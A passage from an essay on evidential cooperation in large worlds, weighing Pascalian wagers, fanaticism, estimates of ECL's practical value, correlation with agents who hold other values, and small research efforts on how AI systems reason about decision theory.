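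Wagers can also favour ignoring ECL. Someone might reason that if acausal influence is real, she has no idea whether her acts do good or harm overall, so she may as well act as though it isn't. The FAQ expresses discomfort with this wager too, and a suspicion that always assuming one isn't clueless would lead to many worse wagers. This is consistent with its aim of resting the case for ECL on reasonably probable premises rather than on whichever hypothesis would make our choices matter most.

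### Is fanaticism a fault?

The only defence left to someone who gives EDT one chance in a trillion is to deny that there is anything wrong with acting on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Wilkinson has defended fanaticism, and a well-known kind of argument for it proceeds in small steps.

It seems reasonable to give up a certain good for a 99 percent chance of something ten times better. It seems just as reasonable to keep making such swaps, each time making the prize ten times better and reducing the chance by a hundredth of its current value. After 2,750 swaps the chance is below one in a trillion. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the last is better than the first. To reject this conclusion, you have to deny that "better than" carries over, or hold that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, makes up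 for losing a hundredth of the chance.

Ignoring very small probabilities is the second way out, and it can have very bad results when many people do it. Suppose a cheap repair would remove a one-in-ten-billion risk that a device kills its owner. If 100 billion owners over the centuries all ignore the risk, the device will kill about ten of them.

But those risks are independent of one another, whereas CDT is right for everybody or for nobody. No matter how many people ignore a one-in-a-trillion credence in EDT, EDT won't turn out to be true for just an unlucky few of them. So the harm done by ignoring small independent risks gives us little reason to act on a decision theory we think almost certainly false.

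The wager also differs from the mugging in what the agent finds improbable. Pascal is almost certain that if he hands over his wallet, he will get nothing. A convinced causal decision theorist who takes one box in Moral Newcomb may fully expect to learn that B held ten doses and that many distant altruists saved lives too. She accepts the same correlations as an evidentialist does, but finds it almost impossible to believe that they give her a reason to choose one box.

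A rule about improbable outcomes therefore doesn't settle what to do about improbable theories. She could be fanatical about outcomes, accepting a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough lives, and still refuse to act on a decision theory she gives one chance in a trillion. My Favourite Theory would permit this refusal, but it has the serious drawback that it would have her ignore EDT even at a credence of 49 percent. A more sensible rule would have her hedge among the theories she takes seriously and disregard the rest.

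There is a practical reason for such a rule. If she considers theories with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, she will have to consider many besides EDT. One could invent a theory on which she should avoid any act that would be good news about distant agents. Its stakes would be as vast as EDT's but would favor the opposite choice, so her decision would depend on which theory was less improbable. If she gave EDT a credence of 1 or 10 percent, she could easily tell, because EDT has serious arguments and defenders and the invented theory has none. But if she gives EDT only one chance in a trillion despite those arguments and defenders, it is hard to see how she could tell whether the invented theory deserves more than that or less.

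## Whether the argument changes what anyone should do

People who take noncausal decision theory seriously can find ECL useful even when the stakes aren't enormous. In a short calculation in his 2017 paper, Oesterheld finds that the size of the multiverse doesn't affect whether we should help distant agents.

### Why the number of agents cancels out

Suppose *n* agents with different values all make the same choice. Each can either produce a benefit of *b*ᵤ for her own values, or produce a benefit of *b*ₒ for each of *k* agents, whom she picks at random from the *n*. Helping one agent's values neither helps nor harms anyone else's. If we serve our own values, so does everyone else, and our values gain *b*ᵤ. If we help others, all *n* agents do the same, and each has a *k*/*n* chance of picking us. Our values then gain *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒ in expectation, which is just *k* × *b*ₒ. We should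 therefore help others whenever

*k* × *b*ₒ > *b*ᵤ.

A bigger multiverse contains more agents who might help us, but also more agents whom each of them could help instead. A person who can either gain 1 unit for her own values or produce 100 units for someone else's should help whether she correlates with a thousand agents or a quadrillion. Oesterheld admits that perfect correlation and exact symmetry are unrealistic, and offers the result only as an illustration.

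His rule assumes that ECL works. We can extend it to someone who thinks ECL may not work, though he doesn't do so himself. Let *c* be her probability that ECL works, and suppose for now that no correlated agent shares her values. If she serves her own values, she gains *b*ᵤ whether or not ECL works. If she helps others, she gains *k* × *b*ₒ if ECL works and nothing if it doesn't. She should therefore help if *c* × *k* × *b*ₒ > *b*ᵤ. When she can give one agent 100 units by giving up 1, *c* has to be above 1 percent. The moderately sceptical person from earlier, who puts *c* at about 5 percent, should help, and someone who puts it at one in a thousand shouldn't.

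The threshold is far lower if many correlated agents share her values. Suppose there are a million of them, including her. If ECL works and she helps, the million give up 1 unit each and their shared values receive 100 million units from others, for a net gain of 99 million. If ECL doesn't work, her choice is no evidence about theirs, and she loses only her own unit. She should then help if *c* is above about one in 100 million. With a trillion like-minded agents, the threshold falls to about one in 100 trillion. This is the evidentialist's wager again, and it can make ECL's practical advice fanatical.

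But large numbers can outweigh only doubts about whether acausal influence is real. Suppose she is sure that it's real, and doubts only that it reaches agents with other values. If it doesn't, her decision to help is evidence that a million like-minded agents are each giving up a unit for nothing. She stands to gain 99 million units if it reaches the others and to lose 1 million if it doesn't, so helping is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that it reaches them is more than 1 percent. Adding more like-minded agents raises the gain and the loss by the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 1 percent.

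| What she doubts | Agents who share her values | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether acausal influence is real | Only her | 1 percent |
| Whether acausal influence is real | 1 million | about 1 in 100 million |
| Whether it reaches agents with other values | 1 million | 1 percent |
| Whether it reaches agents with other values | 1 trillion | 1 percent |

Lukas Gloor discusses the number of participants in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's sequel to its introduction to ECL. He argues that cooperating gets us only a share of other agents' attention, and that this share shrinks as more value systems join. He concludes that the number of participants gives us no strong wager in favour of ECL. The gains come from priorities that several value systems have in common, and from each agent doing what she is unusually well placed to do.

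### When one act serves everybody

The numbers no longer cancel if a single act can benefit all the participants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of people who can spend their wealth either on simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or on something everyone values a little, such as civilizations of happy people. If one of them buys simulations of herself, she should expect correlated agents to buy simulations of themselves, which are worthless to her unless those agents are her exact copies. If she funds happy civilizations, she should expect correlated agents to fund them too, and she values every civilization they fund.

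Her gain depends on how many correlated agents share the common value for each one who shares her private value. Forethought suggests that this ratio could be above 10³⁰. Suppose that, dollar for dollar, she values happy civilizations a thousandth as much as simulations of herself. With a ratio of a million, funding the civilizations is worth about 1,000 times as much to her as funding the simulations if ECL works, so she should do it if she gives ECL more than about a 0.1 percent chance of working. With a ratio of 10³⁰, one chance in 10²⁶ would be enough. Anyone who used the larger ratio to persuade someone nearly certain that ECL fails would be arguing as the mugger does.

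The ratio is very uncertain. Forethought's writers disagree about its size because they disagree about how closely an agent's values correlate with her way of making decisions. They also point out that people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If that reflects what people really want, they wouldn't spend more even if happy civilizations became enormously cheaper to create.

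### What proponents think ECL is worth

Proponents' estimates are much more modest. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports that Oesterheld, in conversation, estimated that acting on ECL is about as valuable as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5. The multiplication would also apply to the resources of agents who share his values and over whom he has strong acausal influence, so the comparison doesn't depend on how many of them there are.

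The AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that learning everything relevant to ECL, including how to put it into practice, would be 5 to 10 percent as valuable as learning everything relevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend. He based this partly on guesses that an AI built to follow ECL's recommendations would be 20 percent as good as an aligned one, and that building it would be 20 percent as tractable. He later said that both 20 percent figures seemed too low, so his overall estimate is presumably too low as well.

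In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden considers work to make misaligned AI systems behave better towards distant civilizations. He estimates that ECL makes this work 1.5 to 10 times as important as it would otherwise be. This estimate is relative, so it doesn't establish how important the work is without ECL.

Finnveden guesses that without ECL, we would care 18 percent as much about a random civilization's values as about our own, since some civilizations will want some of what we want. He also guesses that our average influence on civilizations that don't share our values is a third of our influence on those that do. In his model, ECL multiplies our concern for a random civilization's values by 1 + ⅓ × (1 − *f*)/*f*, where *f* is the fraction he puts at 18 percent. The multiplier is then about 2.5, which would raise that 18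 percent to about 45 percent. The result again doesn't depend on the number of civilizations. Finnveden calls these inputs "terrible", and the result is sensitive to them. If *f* were 1 percent, the multiplier would be 34.

The model also assumes that acausal influence is real. If we gave that a 5 percent chance and ignored the stakes, the multiplier of 2.5 would shrink to about 1.08, which would hardly change anyone's priorities. If we include the stakes, and our influence extends to very many agents, the multiplier returns to nearly 2.5. So even for a moderate sceptic, the stakes can make a considerable difference to what ECL recommends, but 5 percent is too high a probability for the recommendation to be Pascalian.

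### Advice we might follow anyway

Proponents can also reply, without relying on estimates, that if ECL mostly recommends things worth doing for other reasons, we lose little by following it even if it's wrong. In Part 1 of the commentary for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor says that ECL's implications "largely boil down to" being as cooperative as possible towards other value systems. We can start with those we know on Earth, because some distant civilizations probably contain similar value systems. Oesterheld's recommendations include moral pluralism, moral reflection and ordinary cooperation between people.

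CLR's sequel offers the simple rule that we should help other cooperators' values when we can do a lot for them while giving up little, and avoid harming those values for a small gain. Gloor thinks this would be a great rule even for people who don't believe in ECL. The FAQ likewise advises us to leave the details of who correlates with whom to the future, and for now to favour acts that benefit a broad range of agents without setting back our own values much.

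This answers the worry that ECL would require large sacrifices from us. In the extended rule, *b*ᵤ is small, so even someone who doubts ECL loses little by cooperating. But if we should be doing these things anyway, ECL changes very little. It makes a real difference only when it requires us to give up more than we otherwise would, and then the sacrifice is no longer small. Gloor suggests, for example, that someone with an extraordinary opportunity to help another value system should perhaps work on nothing else. Gloor says we would need to be particularly confident that ECL works to make such sacrifices.

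In a companion post, *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden finds that many of the changes are small. ECL gives us a reason to worry slightly less about human extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens might settle some of the space we would have used, but Finnveden doubts that this could halve the importance of preventing such extinction. ECL also gives us a reason to care less about which values win out on Earth, but Finnveden doesn't think this affects many actual decisions.

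A larger change is possible for people whose idea of a good future is complicated and peculiarly human, but whose idea of suffering is widely shared. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten times as many agents share their idea of suffering as share their idea of a good future, and that the correlation with those agents is half as strong on average. Reducing suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to bringing about that future. This would change priorities considerably, and the calculation doesn't involve any tiny probabilities.

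The FAQ's main recommendation is to try hard to ensure that powerful AI systems take part in ECL, whether or not they share our goals. It says this may be urgent, because a misaligned AI, or the people in charge of an aligned one, might never consider the idea. It also acknowledges that this work could set back alignment. That would be a substantial loss, so the work has to be justified by ECL itself.

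### Do we correlate only with people like us?

ECL's critics mostly argue that it makes no practical difference, however large the stakes, because our decisions correlate mainly with those of agents who share our values. DiGiovanni applies this objection to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

A critical LessWrong post from 2023 gives a reason to expect correlation and shared values to go together. For two people's decisions to correlate, they must accept a noncausal decision theory, process evidence in similar ways, and have come across compatible evidence. Even one person might respond differently to the same idea depending on her mood or on who told her about it. So if an agent does decide as we do, we probably have a similar origin, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are much more likely to have a common ancestor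 than to have evolved separately. A similar origin also tends to bring similar values.

The post also argues that agents who correlate with us despite having different values would be an unusual group, so we couldn't infer what they want from what cooperators in general want. We might give up something we care about and promote the wrong values.

The point about moods seems weaker than the one about origins. The post treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, but under EDT, even a small change in probability counts. And if our decisions are that fragile, our influence on people who share our values will be weak too, which leaves the ratio between the two influences unsettled. But the comparison with animals is a good reason to think that ratio is below one.

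It is hard to say how far below. Gloor observes that people in the effective altruism movement who share values sometimes disagree strongly about decision theory, and vice versa. Finnveden adds that the argument for ECL looks much the same whatever one's values are. Some people who mainly want to prevent suffering and some who mainly want to bring about good futures have reasoned about it in similar ways. But these people live on the same planet and read the same papers, so their agreement may not be much evidence about how aliens reason.

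Finnveden guesses that our choices are at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share ours. At 10 percent, giving up 1 unit to produce 100 for others would be worth 10 units, but at half a percent it would be worth only half a unit. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely should still make the exchange, because the average is about 5 percent. One would therefore need some confidence in DiGiovanni's objection before it ruled out very lopsided exchanges like this one, but it could easily rule out exchanges of 5 for 1 or 10 for 1, which are presumably much more common.

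A wager that Oesterheld suggested, in a comment Gloor includes as an endnote, may not give us a reason to cooperate. Suppose that on one view we correlate with 10 agents who share our values and nobody else, while on another we correlate with a million who share them and 200,000 who don't. Far more is at stake on the second view, so the wager is to act as though it were true. But we might instead correlate with a million agents who share our values and none who don't. Just as many like-minded agents would be affected, and we would have no reason to cooperate. A reader's comment beneath Finnveden's post raises this difficulty for one of Treutlein's wagers, pointing out that agents can differ from us in other ways and still strongly share our values.

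### Cluelessness, and acting now

Even if we influence agents with other values, we may be clueless, which means we can't say whether an act's total expected effect is good or bad. The forum commenter who wrote about voting gives an example in which acausal influence has a 10 percent chance of being real. If it is real, the expected value of some act could be anywhere from −5 × 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵¹, and we can't narrow that range. If it isn't, the act's expected value is 10²⁰. The overall expected value is then between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, and the good we can foresee makes no noticeable difference to it.

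Ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't help, because 10 percent isn't tiny. The foreseeable good would outweigh the worst case only if we gave acausal influence a chance below about one in 5 × 10³⁰. The act is impossible to evaluate because of the same stakes that were supposed to make ECL important.

The FAQ replies that this is no more of a problem for ECL than for anything else. If our choices might have unpredictable acausal effects, so might our work on farm animal welfare, whether or not we think about distant agents. This is a good answer to anyone who recommends ignoring ECL as the safe option. But it only shows that ECL is no worse off than other causes, and someone clueless about all of them still has no reason to choose ECL.

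The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a more practical doubt in 2021. He strongly suspected that efforts to influence the multiverse with our current understanding would look very misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them turned out to be right. An idea like this can seem good, then bad, then good again as one thinks more about it, and he believes we are still at an early stage of that process. Even people who are confident in EDT therefore have a reason to study ECL before making large sacrifices for it.

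Few people are studying ECL. CLR's *Overview* of work on ECL says that it "is not currently one of our research priorities", without giving a reason. In 2025, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen sought funding through Manifund's *Acausal safety* page for research on how AI systems reason about decision theory. They argued that such systems might lean towards CDT merely because of how developers train them, and that handling acausal interactions well could multiply the value humanity creates. They also suggested an everyday use for the work, in which an AI system could consider what would happen if every copy of it gave its user the same advice.

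Nguyen's account on the site shows donations of $80,050. She reported in a progress update that the team had turned to measuring and improving how well AI models reason about questions that have no agreed answers, partly so that the models could help with acausal research later. Thomas Larsen, one of the funders, thought it somewhat likely that the project would make no progress, and wasn't sure that progress would do more good than harm. He donated anyway because he trusted the team and thought it was good to have some people working on the problem.
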